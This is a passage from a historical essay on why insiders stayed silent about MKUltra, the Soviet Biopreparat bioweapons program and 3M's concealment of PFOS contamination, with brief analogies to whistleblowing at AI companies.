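The CIA paid most outside researchers through foundations that it controlled or used as fronts. Gittinger helped run one of them, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology. He testified that many recipients did not know where the money came from, that they could publish whatever they liked, and that the CIA never asked them for anything. One grant paid for a study of Hungarian refugees. A scientist on such a grant had nothing to report, because the work was ordinary and the funder looked like any other charity. The society also paid for Ewen Cameron's experiments on patients at McGill University.

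Inside each institution, only a few "key individuals" knew of the CIA's role, and they also had reason to keep it secret. Helms had argued against using contracts partly because qualified researchers did not want to sign an agreement that could damage their reputations if it came out. At Georgetown University, Charles Geschickter, a professor of pathology, ran a medical fund through which the CIA gave $375,000 toward a new hospital wing. In return, the CIA expected a sixth of the space, cover jobs for three of its biochemists, and patients for experiments. The federal government matched the gift because it looked private. At least two other members of the fund's board knew what it was for, but the university did not know who the donor was.

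CIA staff also worked in compartments, and some preferred it that way. Philip Goldman, the project officer who handed over White's money, told the senators he had no knowledge of what White was doing, "nor did I seek knowledge." Kennedy then produced a review of the San Francisco work that Goldman had signed in 1963, which discussed covert field trials and how well they worked. Goldman replied that he had only repeated what White told him. Gittinger admitted he had known of tests on unwitting people. He had visited the San Francisco safe house four or five times to interview prostitutes about sexual habits and street drugs, but said he had no direct knowledge of how the drugs were given. Harry Giordano, who became head of the Bureau of Narcotics while White was working for the CIA, told Gottlieb that he had received only a general briefing and had given his blessing without wanting the details.

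Need-to-know rules made this attitude easy to defend. An insider who avoided the details could honestly say later that he had not known them.

The rules also shut out the people most likely to object. The CIA's medical office considered LSD "medically dangerous" and wanted a doctor to examine each subject first, but Gottlieb's unit excluded the office from MKUltra. Houston, who had protested after Olson's death, did not learn of the later tests until the 1970s. John McCone, who succeeded Dulles as director, testified that nobody had described them in a way that "would have turned on all the lights," although one of Gottlieb's assistants recalled annual briefings for the director. The Army did not learn from Olson's death. In 1959 its intelligence staff found no case of lasting harm from LSD, and the Army later gave the drug to unwitting prisoners abroad.

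Insiders' failure to recognize wrongdoing explains less of the silence here than at Tuskegee. The inspector general wrote in 1957 that some of the chemical work was "not only unorthodox but unethical and sometimes illegal." He concluded that the chief of clandestine operations, rather than the chief doctor, should judge it, and that the agency must hide it from the American public. His inspectors did not find White's safe houses that year.

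### The 1963 review

In the spring of 1963, an inspector named John Vance accidentally discovered the safe-house tests near the end of a long survey of Gottlieb's division. John Earman, by then the inspector general, raised the tests with Helms, who had become head of the clandestine branch. Helms agreed to brief McCone but doubted that the deputy director, Marshall Carter, needed to know. In May, Helms reported that McCone had "indicated no disagreement" and that the testing would therefore continue. McCone's executive assistant later testified that approval by silence was not uncommon, and was more likely for sensitive projects because people wanted little in writing.

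Earman wrote up his findings anyway, in a single "Eyes Only" draft. He found that Gottlieb's division kept no records of how it planned or approved the tests, and that only two people there had full knowledge of the program. White and his colleagues were not trained observers and seldom saw their subjects after the first few hours. Several subjects had been ill for hours or days, at least one in a hospital, and the agents could only make "guarded inquiry" afterwards. Earman also noted that some CIA officers had basic moral objections to using the drugs in operations, one of the few traces of dissent in the lower ranks.

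Earman recommended an end to tests on unwitting American citizens. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his report, he weighed the possible benefits against the risk of exposure and damage to the CIA. He was content for the agency to keep using the drugs on foreigners abroad, which he thought would serve as a test.

When officials met in Carter's office to settle the matter, Helms and Gottlieb wanted to keep testing, but Earman, Carter and Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's executive director, did not. Kirkpatrick had been inspector general for most of the 1950s, and the Church Committee suggested that he might have ended the tests in 1957 if he had known about them then. That seems too favorable to him, since the report on Subproject 3 had reached the inspector general in 1954.

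McCone froze the tests but did not ban them, and Helms kept asking for a decision. In November 1964 Helms warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, but conceded that "we have no answer to the moral issue." Nobody has found a record that the freeze ended. The rest of the program carried on under tighter controls and with less money each year, until it stopped in the late 1960s. The CIA disciplined nobody and did not try to find the people White had drugged, and there is no evidence that it told Congress.

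Internal reporting stopped the worst part of MKUltra because Earman had the authority to investigate Gottlieb's division and could take his findings to the director. But he argued largely that the tests endangered the CIA, and once they had stopped, that danger was a reason to keep quiet about them.

### The destruction of the files

In January 1973 Helms, by then the CIA's director, and Gottlieb were both about to retire. Helms told the Church Committee that Gottlieb suggested destroying the MKUltra files. Gottlieb testified that he destroyed them on Helms's spoken order, and Helms confirmed giving it. Helms explained that people who had helped the agency should not face "follow-up or questions, embarrassment."

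The CIA's own rules required that a stranger be able to reconstruct the whole story from retired files years later. At least one of Gottlieb's assistants protested the destruction of the MKUltra files, arguing that the research had cost millions of dollars and would be hard to recreate. Without the files, the agency could not trace the people it had drugged or offer them medical help.

### How the program came out

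James Schlesinger replaced Helms in February 1973. That spring he learned from the press that the CIA had given equipment to Howard Hunt, a former officer working for the Nixon White House. Hunt had later organized a burglary at the office of the psychiatrist of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. On May 9 Schlesinger ordered every employee to report to him any activity, past or present, that might fall outside the agency's legal charter. He invited former employees to do the same.

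The replies and related papers filled almost 700 pages, which became known as the "Family Jewels." They covered wiretaps on journalists, mail opening, assassination plots and spying on antiwar activists, and included some references to drug tests. William Colby, who became director that September, briefed leading members of the congressional committees that oversaw the agency, and the file remained secret.

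On December 22, 1974, the *New York Times* reporter Seymour Hersh revealed a large illegal CIA operation against the antiwar movement. His story was not about drugs, but it also reported that the check Schlesinger had ordered had turned up dozens of other illegal activities, which made it hard for the government to treat the spying as an isolated lapse. In January 1975 President Gerald Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, and the Senate set up the Church Committee. The commission's report that June described an unnamed Army employee who had fallen from a window after the CIA gave him LSD. Olson's family recognized him and learned, more than 21 years after his death, that he had been drugged.

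The Senate investigators had the 1963 report but little else. Most of the people involved had left the CIA, and the others said they could not remember the details. CIA staff searched for more papers and found almost nothing on the experiments themselves.

John Marks, a former State Department official, then filed a freedom of information request. Frank Laubinger, the CIA employee who handled it, decided to check every file with a possible link to Gottlieb's unit, including its budget section's files. In March 1977 he found seven boxes of MKUltra papers. The budget section had sent them to a storage center in 1970, against normal practice, so both Gottlieb in 1973 and the searchers in 1975 had missed them. The boxes held around 8,000 pages, mostly vouchers and approvals for payments, but they also included enough project proposals to identify the subprojects, the researchers and the institutions.

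Laubinger told the senators that he succeeded because he was thorough. In 1975, he said, staff had filled the hallways with boxes in a frantic effort to comply, and people searching in a rush miss things. Kennedy said that Marks had "accomplished what two U.S. Senate committees could not." Marks could not compel anyone, but his request gave Laubinger a reason to search slowly. Gottlieb still had to explain himself in person. He testified that September in closed session, with immunity from prosecution, according to HistoryNet's *Gottlieb Testifies On CIA Drug Program*.

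### Asking for reports from the top

Within weeks of Schlesinger's order, employees reported a range of abuses that some insiders had known about for up to 20 years. The simple rule for deciding whether to speak helps explain why. Speaking was more likely to have an effect because the person asking for reports could act on them. Retaliation was less likely because a director could hardly punish employees for obeying him. Loyalty to the agency also now favored reporting. But the Watergate scandal was at its height, and some people may have come forward to get their own version on record first, so we can't tell from the replies how many would have answered such an order in a quieter year.

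The order came four months after MKUltra's files were destroyed. It also relied on employees to recognize that something might be illegal, but compartmentalization meant that most of them knew only a fragment of the program. Outside scientists who did not know they had worked for the CIA could not respond.

The reports also went only to the director, who could decide to do nothing with them. According to a note in the file, Carl Duckett, the head of the CIA's science directorate, thought it unwise for the director to say that he knew of Gottlieb's drug program. Schlesinger left in July to become secretary of defense. A newspaper story published 19 months after the order finally started the inquiries that reached the Olson family.

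Turner told the senators in 1977 that he could not imagine such a program happening again. He thought someone at the CIA would go over his head to the Intelligence Oversight Board, which Ford had created the year before to hear such concerns. The board was an improvement, because White's victims had had no such body to protect them. But employees can only report what they know, and Earman had found just two people in Gottlieb's division who knew the whole of MKUltra.

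## The Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat, 1970s to 1992

Insiders in the Soviet biological weapons program had no independent official to report to, such as the CIA's inspector general. The Communist Party's leaders had approved the program themselves, in breach of a treaty, and no legislature or court could overrule them. Insiders stayed silent until a senior manager defected to Britain in 1989.

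### A weapons program with a civilian front

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. President Richard Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and in April 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in testimony for the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program months earlier. The treaty included no inspections that might have caught this, because American and Soviet negotiators had cut them from the British draft.

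Some of the push for the program came from scientists. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favor of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theories, and by 1970 Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov saw that the leadership would pay to catch up if he promised weapons. He supposedly remarked that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Ambitious biologists therefore had a professional reason to want the program to continue.

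Biopreparat, the largest civilian arm of the Soviet biological weapons program, posed as a pharmaceutical enterprise. No staff records are public, so its size can only be estimated. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek (1998) told Congress that Biopreparat had about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities and that the whole Soviet program had more than 60,000 people. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 25,000 to 32,000 people worked in a network of military and civilian institutes, plus about 10,000 in Defense Ministry laboratories. It also says that Biopreparat's staff was split roughly evenly between work on weapons and work on cures and antidotes, so the number who knowingly made weapons was smaller than any of these totals.

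Ken Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, was an army doctor who became Biopreparat's first deputy director. His memoir *Biohazard* is the fullest inside account, but historians doubt parts of it. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), with Jens Kuhn, reject the claim that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. Slides on the book from CISSM (2013), a University of Maryland security research center, note that Alibek did not mention such a warhead when American officials debriefed him. The slides also dismiss the story, which Alibek supports, that Soviet forces used a bacterial weapon near Stalingrad in 1942. Alibek later had a commercial interest in the subject. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that he was raising money for a drug factory that would sell to the US government's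 emergency stockpile.

Members of the British and American team that inspected Soviet sites in 1991 told a reviewer for The New York Review of Books that *Biohazard* contained many inaccuracies but did not exaggerate the scale of the program. Alibek's account of his own motives is somewhat more credible than his technical claims, because much of it is unflattering to him.

The interviews in the standard history were mostly with bench scientists and their managers, as Carus (2014) points out in a *Book Review*. No military officer who ran the program has spoken about it except to deny it existed or to call it defensive. The evidence on why people kept silent therefore comes from civilians who eventually talked.

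### Two cover stories and a clearance

Biopreparat had one cover story for outsiders and another for many of its own staff. According to CISSM's slides, the "open legend" was that an institute did civilian research, and about 15% of the work was civilian to make this believable. The "closed legend" was that the institute worked on defense against biological attack. Only people with an "F clearance" officially learned that the work was offensive. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance.

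The closed legend was useful because it explained away whatever might make a scientist suspicious. Vaccine research and weapons research both require dangerous microbes, secrecy and military customers, so someone who noticed all three could still believe the work was for protection. But Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, remarked that only someone with milk still on their lips could have failed to understand what the work was for. If he was right, the cover story mainly let scientists avoid admitting what they knew, much as need-to-know rules did at the CIA.

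Vladimir Pasechnik's experience suggests that the deception worked for a time. He became director of a new Biopreparat institute in Leningrad in 1974. According to the obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik*, he believed its work was entirely civilian. The institute began operating in 1981, and over the next two years he realized that it was part of a weapons program.

A scientist who knew the purpose of the work might not have known that it was illegal. *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles that banned the weapons and required countries to destroy them. Scientists at the Defense Ministry's institutes heard about the ban but were also assured that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat's scientists claim that nobody told them about the ban. This claim helps excuse them, but *Pravda*'s omission makes it more believable.

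### Rewards and surveillance

Senior staff were well rewarded. Alibek rose to colonel by 1987, received a decoration for a successful weapons test, and had privileges that the army reserved for its upper ranks. As a physician, he had sworn to do no harm, and he wrote that he could not reconcile the purpose of his results with "the pleasure I derived from research." Managers also got used to danger. At one plant, by his account, the pressure to produce caused one or two accidents a week, and his superiors considered this a minor drawback.

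The KGB, the Soviet security service, kept two departments in each institute that controlled documents and all communications, so a scientist could not easily copy a file or write to a colleague abroad. Alibek describes a civilian engineer named Markin, who worked for the KGB on disguising the plants' waste. Markin asked to retire to a collective farm near the city of Gorky, where his mother lived, and insisted that he was no traitor. The KGB put him under watch. Later, Alibek heard that Markin had gone swimming after drinking and never come back. When Alibek asked whether someone had murdered him, the only answer he got was that Markin was no longer a worry.

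Alibek is the only source for this story, and the drowning may have been an accident. But Markin had not threatened to disclose anything, and he became a security problem just by wanting to leave.

It is difficult to say how much fear mattered for people who never tried to leave. Alibek told PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* that he was "a strong supporter of this program" and thought it his duty to hide it from Western inspectors. He does not describe being frightened into silence, and belief and ambition seem to have been enough. A deterrent was more necessary for people with doubts, but fewer of them reached positions that let them publish a memoir later.

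### The belief that the United States was doing the same

Every former weapons scientist Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been required to attend KGB briefings. The KGB told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to as well. The agency offered no evidence, and some listeners found the briefings crude.

Unlike fear, this belief makes the program look like protection. Someone who accepts it, in a weapons laboratory or in an AI company racing its competitors, expects that stopping would leave a dangerous technology in a rival's hands. In the rule for deciding whether to speak, *B*, the importance of stopping the harm, then becomes negative. They would stay silent even if they had perfect legal protection and were certain they would be heard.

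Soviet scientists also had no good way to check the claim. The United States had opened its former weapons laboratories to visitors, and the Soviet health minister toured them in August 1972. He complained that the visit was superficial. Those who distrusted Nixon's decision could suppose the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies.

American officials made the confusion worse. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American weapons research to Soviet intelligence. After November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that a secret program continued, until the White House and the CIA found out in 1971. Historians disagree about the effect. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the standard history's suggestion that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work.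 Two years later Leitenberg, who co-wrote that history, told Congress that in his view the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Later Politburo papers never refer to it, and Soviet officials he had interviewed gave him no reason to think otherwise.

Alibek came to believe that the most senior Soviet officials must have known that the United States had no biological weapons program, and that he and his colleagues had been "victims of our own gullibility." In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that inspected suspected American weapons sites. His superior, General Yury Kalinin, told him to bring back evidence of weapons, but he found none and resigned soon afterwards. This suggests that his belief in an American program had helped keep him in Biopreparat. However, the Soviet Union also dissolved that December, and the New York Review's critic thought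 Alibek had simply gone over to the winning side.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax, a disease people normally catch from infected animals. The city had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19, which belonged to the Defense Ministry rather than Biopreparat. The outbreak still threatened to expose the whole program, because doctors, local officials and bereaved families had seen its effects.

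Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Moscow physicians who had worked on it later told American scientists that there had been 96 cases and 64 deaths, and that everyone who died had eaten the meat. Local authorities burned uninspected meat at highway checkpoints and put up posters warning people against it. Fire brigades also washed the outsides of buildings and trees, which contaminated meat would not explain. The KGB confiscated the hospital records. According to Alibek, its officers also posed as doctors and took false death certificates to victims' families.

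Some doctors had reason to doubt the meat story. Pathologists in the city examined 42 of the dead and kept notes showing that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. Alibek told PBS's *Plague War* that dozens of such cases at once were a clear sign to a physician of what had happened. Yet Sverdlovsk doctors did not publicly question the meat story until 1990, when the Russian press began to print articles about it, and the pathologists did not publish their findings until 1993. Ignorance does not explain the delay, since they had kept the evidence for 14 years. They published once doing so had become possible and safer.

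Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking for permission to investigate the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak since the early 1980s. When two of the Soviet physicians toured the United States in 1988, he and three future co-authors found their account plausible but wanted more evidence. His team visited Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and again in August 1993, and published the results in *Science* as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994).

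Without hospital records, the team had to rebuild the list of patients from other sources. They obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, the pathologists' notes and surviving hospital lists. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families. Meselson told Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*, that the team had feared being thrown out, but "Everybody gave them tea and cake." The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

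The team then worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 people whose home and work addresses they had, 60 had probably been in a strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five of the 60 lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military reserve classes that week at an army base inside the strip. The classes began on Monday, April 2, and the first patients fell ill two days later. Livestock died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

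Meselson and colleagues used weather records from the city's airport to date the release. On April 2 the wind blew along the strip from early morning until evening, while fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month showed wind from that direction. They concluded that the bacteria had escaped from Compound 19 during that day and drifted south.

Contaminated meat could not plausibly produce this pattern, and this conclusion does not depend on any insider's word. The study could not establish what the facility had been doing or why the release occurred. Alibek says workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and the next shift started up without a replacement. He placed this on a Friday night, but the release was on a Monday, so his account of the cause may be broadly right even if some details are wrong.

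### Leaving in order to speak

An insider who wanted to object to the program would have had to tell someone who already knew about it or someone who could do nothing. CISSM's slides list only four people who knew everything by 1990: the defense minister, the head of the KGB, the Party secretary for the defense industry, and Mikhail Gorbachev. Other officials knew enough to recognize the government's denials as false. That year Alibek delivered the program's written denial of Western accusations to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who replied that he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that "none of what is written here is true." The government kept denying the program.

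Pasechnik had grown unhappy by the mid-1980s and began planning to defect in 1988, but the authorities had never let him travel abroad. In 1989 they rewarded his performance with a trip to France to sign an equipment contract. He went to the British embassy in Paris instead. Few of his colleagues could have done the same, because permission to travel went to people the state trusted. A junior scientist who got out would also have known far less.

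Outside the country, Pasechnik could reach governments able to pressure Moscow, and the KGB could no longer easily punish him. He spent months answering British and American officials' questions. In May 1990 their governments formally asked the Soviet Union to end the program. To avoid weakening Gorbachev, they also asked to settle the matter quietly, so the Western public did not hear Pasechnik's story. His name first appeared in the British press in The Spectator (January 1993).

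Leitenberg counts as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 when President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher or their officials pressed Gorbachev or his foreign minister about the program, without success. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the program while he denied it. This record casts doubt on Alibek's suggestion to PBS that similar pressure after Sverdlovsk would have ended the program by the mid-1980s.

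British and American inspectors visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibek hosted them under orders to mislead them, and his colleagues had covered up what they could. The inspectors still found clear evidence of a weapons program. After visiting the United States that December, Alibek resigned from his posts. He told The Independent that the KGB wanted to talk to him and that someone was following him. In the autumn of 1992 he fled to America, where he described the program to US officials.

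By then Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, had admitted that the program existed. He had been Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, and in May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted the military's part in the outbreak there. According to Leitenberg, the United States forced the admission about the program, and another defector from Pasechnik's old institute helped Western governments get a formal admission that September.

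Pasechnik's defection turned Western suspicion into detailed knowledge, but it is less clear that it ended the program. Alibek credited Pasechnik's revelations with prompting Gorbachev to stop it. However, Leitenberg's documents show that the Politburo was discussing destroying the stockpiles from 1986, three years before the defection, and that research continued until 1992. The collapse of the Soviet state probably did as much to end the program as anything the defectors revealed.

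Yeltsin promised to dismiss the generals who had run the program but never did. Scientists who spoke openly about weapons research still faced reprisals. Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* describes how Russia persecuted chemists who had denounced the military complex behind a new nerve agent, Novichok. Russian law still makes it a crime to reveal details of secret programs from before 1992, and the Defense Ministry's three main biological laboratories remained closed to foreign inspectors when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

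## 3M and the fluorochemicals found in human blood, 1970s to 2000

In 1975, 3M matched one of its chemicals to a compound in the blood of ordinary Americans. It did not tell the government for more than 20 years, even though US law required the company to tell regulators about dangerous findings. Its scientists were not subject to any secrecy law or police surveillance.

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a family of chemicals built around bonds between carbon and fluorine. These bonds are so strong that PFAS withstand heat, repel oil and water, and hardly break down in nature, which is why newspapers call them "forever chemicals." 3M, based in Minnesota, began making them commercially in the 1950s. Its fabric protector Scotchgard and a coating for food packaging contained compounds that turn into one of them, PFOS, and its firefighting foam contained PFOS itself. 3M sold a close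 relative, PFOA, to DuPont for making Teflon. According to ProPublica, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in 2024 that PFOS was likely to cause cancer and that it considered no level safe.

### What 3M knew by 1980

In August 1975 Warren Guy, a researcher at the University of Florida, called 3M. Guy and Donald Taves of the University of Rochester had found an unidentified fluorine compound in blood from five cities in New York and Texas, and Guy wondered whether Scotchgard was the source. One of the 3M people on the call wrote in an internal memo, *Telephone Conversation* (1975), "We plead ignorance." The writer thought the least unlikely source was a fluorochemical that 3M sold to DuPont, but did not mention this to Guy. Later that month Guy asked another 3M scientist, J. D. LaZerte, what was in the company's products. LaZerte said they were proprietary and warned him not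 to speculate.

3M's laboratory then compared some of its own compounds with the data that Guy and Taves had presented at a conference. In November 1975 it found that PFOS matched, according to *Organic Fluorine Compounds in Blood*, an internal 3M chronology. Its chemists visited Taves in Rochester and analyzed samples for him, but a longer version of the chronology doesn't include the match in its list of what they told him in September 1976. Guy and Taves continued to report that the compound was probably PFOA. In 1979 they sent 3M's laboratory a paper to review. According to Richard Newmark, a 3M chemist, company lawyers urged the chemists not to reveal that the compound was PFOS. His recollection, from almost 20 years later, is the only source for the lawyers' advice.

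Guy and Taves published their finding that human blood probably contained an industrial fluorochemical, but 3M did not disclose which chemical it was or how it affected animals.

Lori Swanson, who sued 3M as Minnesota's attorney general, attached many of the company's papers and the state's 2017 court brief to her *Testimony of Lori Swanson* (2019) before a House subcommittee. The brief argues one side of the case but quotes 3M's documents. The minutes of a 1978 meeting describe the fluorochemicals as "more toxic than was previously believed." ProPublica reports that in one study, a daily dose of 4.5 milligrams of PFOS per kilogram of body weight could kill a monkey within weeks, though people normally take in far less. In July 1979 a 3M scientist noted that the chemicals stayed in the body for a long time and wrote that it was "paramount to begin now" assessing whether they caused cancer.

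3M also had some reassuring evidence. In 1976 it found that workers at one plant had up to 1,000 times the normal level of organic fluorine in their blood, but medical examinations that winter found no abnormalities that the company could attribute to the chemicals. 3M's medical director published similar results in 1980. By then 3M knew that PFOS was in the blood of the general population, that it persisted in the body and that it was toxic to animals at high doses. It did not know whether the traces in ordinary people were harmful, and it had not done the long-term research needed to find out.

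The Toxic Substances Control Act requires manufacturers to tell the EPA immediately about information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 2000, 3M submitted 30 PFAS-related studies under that rule for the first time, some of them from the 1970s. The EPA fined the company $1.5 million in 2006, little more than a day's sales of the products 3M had given up, which had brought in more than $480 million a year.

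Some employees objected internally. Eric Reiner, a 3M scientist, wanted to test whether the company's fluorochemical surfactants (ingredients of cleaning products and foams) were biodegradable, as customers and German regulators believed. His division refused, partly because it was certain the results would be bad. In 1988 Reiner told a contractor by telephone that one of 3M's foams did not biodegrade. The foam's distributor complained to 3M about the extra costs and asked that Reiner speak to it first in future. That December he wrote to colleagues that it was not in 3M's long-term interest to perpetuate "the myth" that the surfactants were biodegradable. According to the state's brief, the company did nothing to correct it.

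### Kris Hansen's blood tests

In the late 1990s, Kris Hansen was a chemist in 3M's environmental laboratory and did not know this history. Her boss, Jim Johnson, assigned her to test blood. Democracy Now!'s *PFAS Cover-Up*, an interview with the journalist Sharon Lerner, reports that the plan was to compare workers' blood with that of the general population, which Hansen expected to be clean. Hansen found PFOS in every sample from dozens of blood banks. Lerner told Hansen's story in a 2024 investigation for ProPublica and The New Yorker.

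Hansen's managers suggested that her equipment was contaminated, a reasonable worry given how many products contained the chemical. They bought more machines, each costing more than a car, and had her repeat the tests at the manufacturer's offices. At times she doubted her own work. Finding blood without PFOS settled the matter. Samples collected before 3M sold the products were clean, and so were samples from rural China, where few people used them. Contaminated equipment would have made those samples test positive too.

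In 1998 Hansen met Newmark, who told her about Guy and Taves and about the lawyers' advice. Her notes from the meeting became an exhibit in Minnesota's lawsuit. She now knew that the company had been aware of the blood findings for two decades, but she did not know about the animal studies, which 3M had kept from many of its employees.

In 1999 Hansen presented her results to 3M's top executives, including the chief executive, Livio DeSimone. By her account, they asked why she had done the research, who had told her to do it and whom she had informed, while DeSimone appeared to fall asleep. Soon afterwards her boss told her that another scientist would lead the PFOS research. She would mostly analyze samples for other people and was not to ask questions about the results. She felt she was being punished.

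Johnson told Lerner that he had identified PFOS in a blood-bank sample in the 1970s and had known "within 20 minutes" that it would not break down in nature. He gave Hansen the assignment without telling her this, because he knew she would find the chemical and document it thoroughly. "It was time," he said. If this account is right, Johnson kept quiet for 20 years and then arranged for someone else to rediscover the chemical. But he gave the account long afterwards, and it makes his silence look better.

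### Why the reassurance worked

3M's executives convinced Hansen that the amounts of PFOS in people's blood were safe, according to ProPublica. The company's medical director took the same position in May 2000, telling *The New York Times* that the chemical "isn't a health issue now, and it won't be a health issue." Hansen did not tell her story publicly until she contacted Lerner in 2023, more than 20 years after her reassignment.

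Hansen was an expert in measuring chemicals, and she had found PFOS in human blood. Whether a few parts per billion could hurt anyone was a question for toxicologists and physicians, and scientists normally have to rely on colleagues for questions outside their own field. Hansen's superiors had professional authority on that question as well as authority over her job.

They also had a plausible argument that traces in everyone else should be harmless, since factory workers with hundreds of times more fluorine in their blood seemed healthy. But checking a limited number of working adults could easily miss cancers that take decades to appear, and could not show what the chemical did to a fetus. A toxicologist might have raised these points, but Hansen would have needed the animal studies to see that the company had specific reasons to worry. In 1997 a 3M safety sheet for a product containing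 a compound related to PFOA included a cancer warning, but Swanson testified that the company removed the warning the same year.

In the simple rule for deciding whether to speak, reassurance brings *B* close to zero because it removes the worry a person might have revealed. A contract, by contrast, can stop people from revealing worries they still have, which was the issue in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.

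Hansen's reassignment is a second possible explanation. She learned from it that questions were unwelcome, and she lost the work that might have helped her find out more. The two explanations are hard to separate, since someone whose career has just suffered also has a reason to accept that the problem isn't serious. Lerner established that Hansen's direct bosses knew PFOS was in the public's blood, but some of the executives who reassured her may have believed what they said.

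### Richard Purdy's resignation letter

Richard Purdy worked at 3M at the same time and knew about the same contamination, but as an ecotoxicologist, a specialist in how chemicals harm wildlife, he could judge for himself whether the levels mattered. He had estimated the risk to sea mammals from the PFOS in fish meal and put the probability of harm at more than 100%. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, he presumably meant that the estimated exposure exceeded the harmful level. His figure relied on preliminary data. The 3M committee that decided what to report to the EPA wanted a validated measurement first, but three months later nobody had made one.

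On March 28, 1999, Purdy resigned in a letter that called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB," a class of banned industrial chemicals. The email header in *Rich Purdy's resignation* (Purdy, 1999) shows that he sent the letter to 3M colleagues, including Reiner, and copied two EPA addresses. Most of the letter lists delays. He had spent seven months asking to hire risk consultants, and nine months asking for a chemical sample that the division apparently already had. 3M's ecotoxicologists had been urging the company to allow a proper risk assessment for more than 20 years. The company had also told staff not to write down their thoughts or discuss the issues by email, because the messages might come out in a lawsuit. Purdy wrote that this had stifled discussion of the ethics.

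Purdy's most specific charge was about a notice that 3M sent the EPA in May 1998. Shortly before, the company had found PFOS in the blood of eaglets that had eaten only fish their parents caught in remote lakes. This meant the chemical had spread far from any factory and was moving up the food chain. But 3M reported only that PFOS was in the blood of animals, which he called true but incomplete.

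On May 26, 1999, 3M executive Charles Reich sent the EPA a supplement with the missing information, and the timing strongly suggests that Purdy's letter prompted it. The state's brief also credits Purdy with helping to start the EPA's investigation, but it dates that investigation to 1998, before he wrote the letter. 3M's own notice to the agency more likely prompted the investigation, and Hansen's results probably led to the notice. In March 1998 Reich had overruled a committee of 3M scientists that wanted to tell the EPA about fluorochemicals in the general population's blood, but the company sent its notice two months later.

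Purdy stayed at 3M in April 1999, although accounts of the case often suggest that he left then. A manager's letter to Purdy's wife that month (3M, 1999) mentions "productive discussions" and his decision to stay. She had told the company that he was returning with her "most grudging support." She acknowledged that the couple owed their home and farm largely to his pay, but was ready to give them up. FOX 9's *3M watchdog says he 'agonized' over PFAS chemicals in video deposition* reports that he said in a deposition 18 years later that he had "agonized" over quitting. He left in February 2000 after 19 years at the company and took up breeding draft horses, according to Minnesota Public Radio (2005).

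Purdy's specialty probably doesn't fully explain why he acted and Hansen did not. He had spent a year asking for tests and getting excuses, so he had direct evidence that the company was stalling. Out of guilt, he had also begun disclosing the contamination to customers he knew, before 3M told them. But copying in the EPA made the biggest practical difference, because his colleagues had pressed the same points internally for two decades without success.

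### The phase-out and 3M's explanation

In May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related products. The same day, the EPA released a document saying that PFOS combined persistence, accumulation in living things and toxicity "to an extraordinary degree," according to San Diego Earth Times' *The Scotchgard Papers*. The agency followed with a hazard assessment in August. Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001) reports its estimate that PFOS had a half-life of about four years, meaning half of a dose would still be in the body after that time.

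3M described the phase-out as voluntary and said it had learned only in 1997 that the chemicals were widespread in human blood. Reich told *The Washington Post* that finding PFOS in blood-bank supplies had been "a complete surprise." He may have been surprised, but the company's laboratory had matched the fluorochemical in human blood to PFOS in 1975. On its website, 3M says that research it conducted or sponsored found PFOS and PFOA, typically at low levels, in people and the environment, alongside hundreds of other substances. The company told ProPublica in a written statement that its approach had changed along with the science, society's expectations and its own expectations of itself.

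Several former 3M employees testified that staff marked almost every document about the fluorochemicals as a confidential communication with lawyers, whether or not a lawyer was involved. But Larry Zobel, the company's medical director, told Minnesota Public Radio that the stamping had lasted only briefly and that "we always knew everything would be transparent."

### How lawsuits made the documents public

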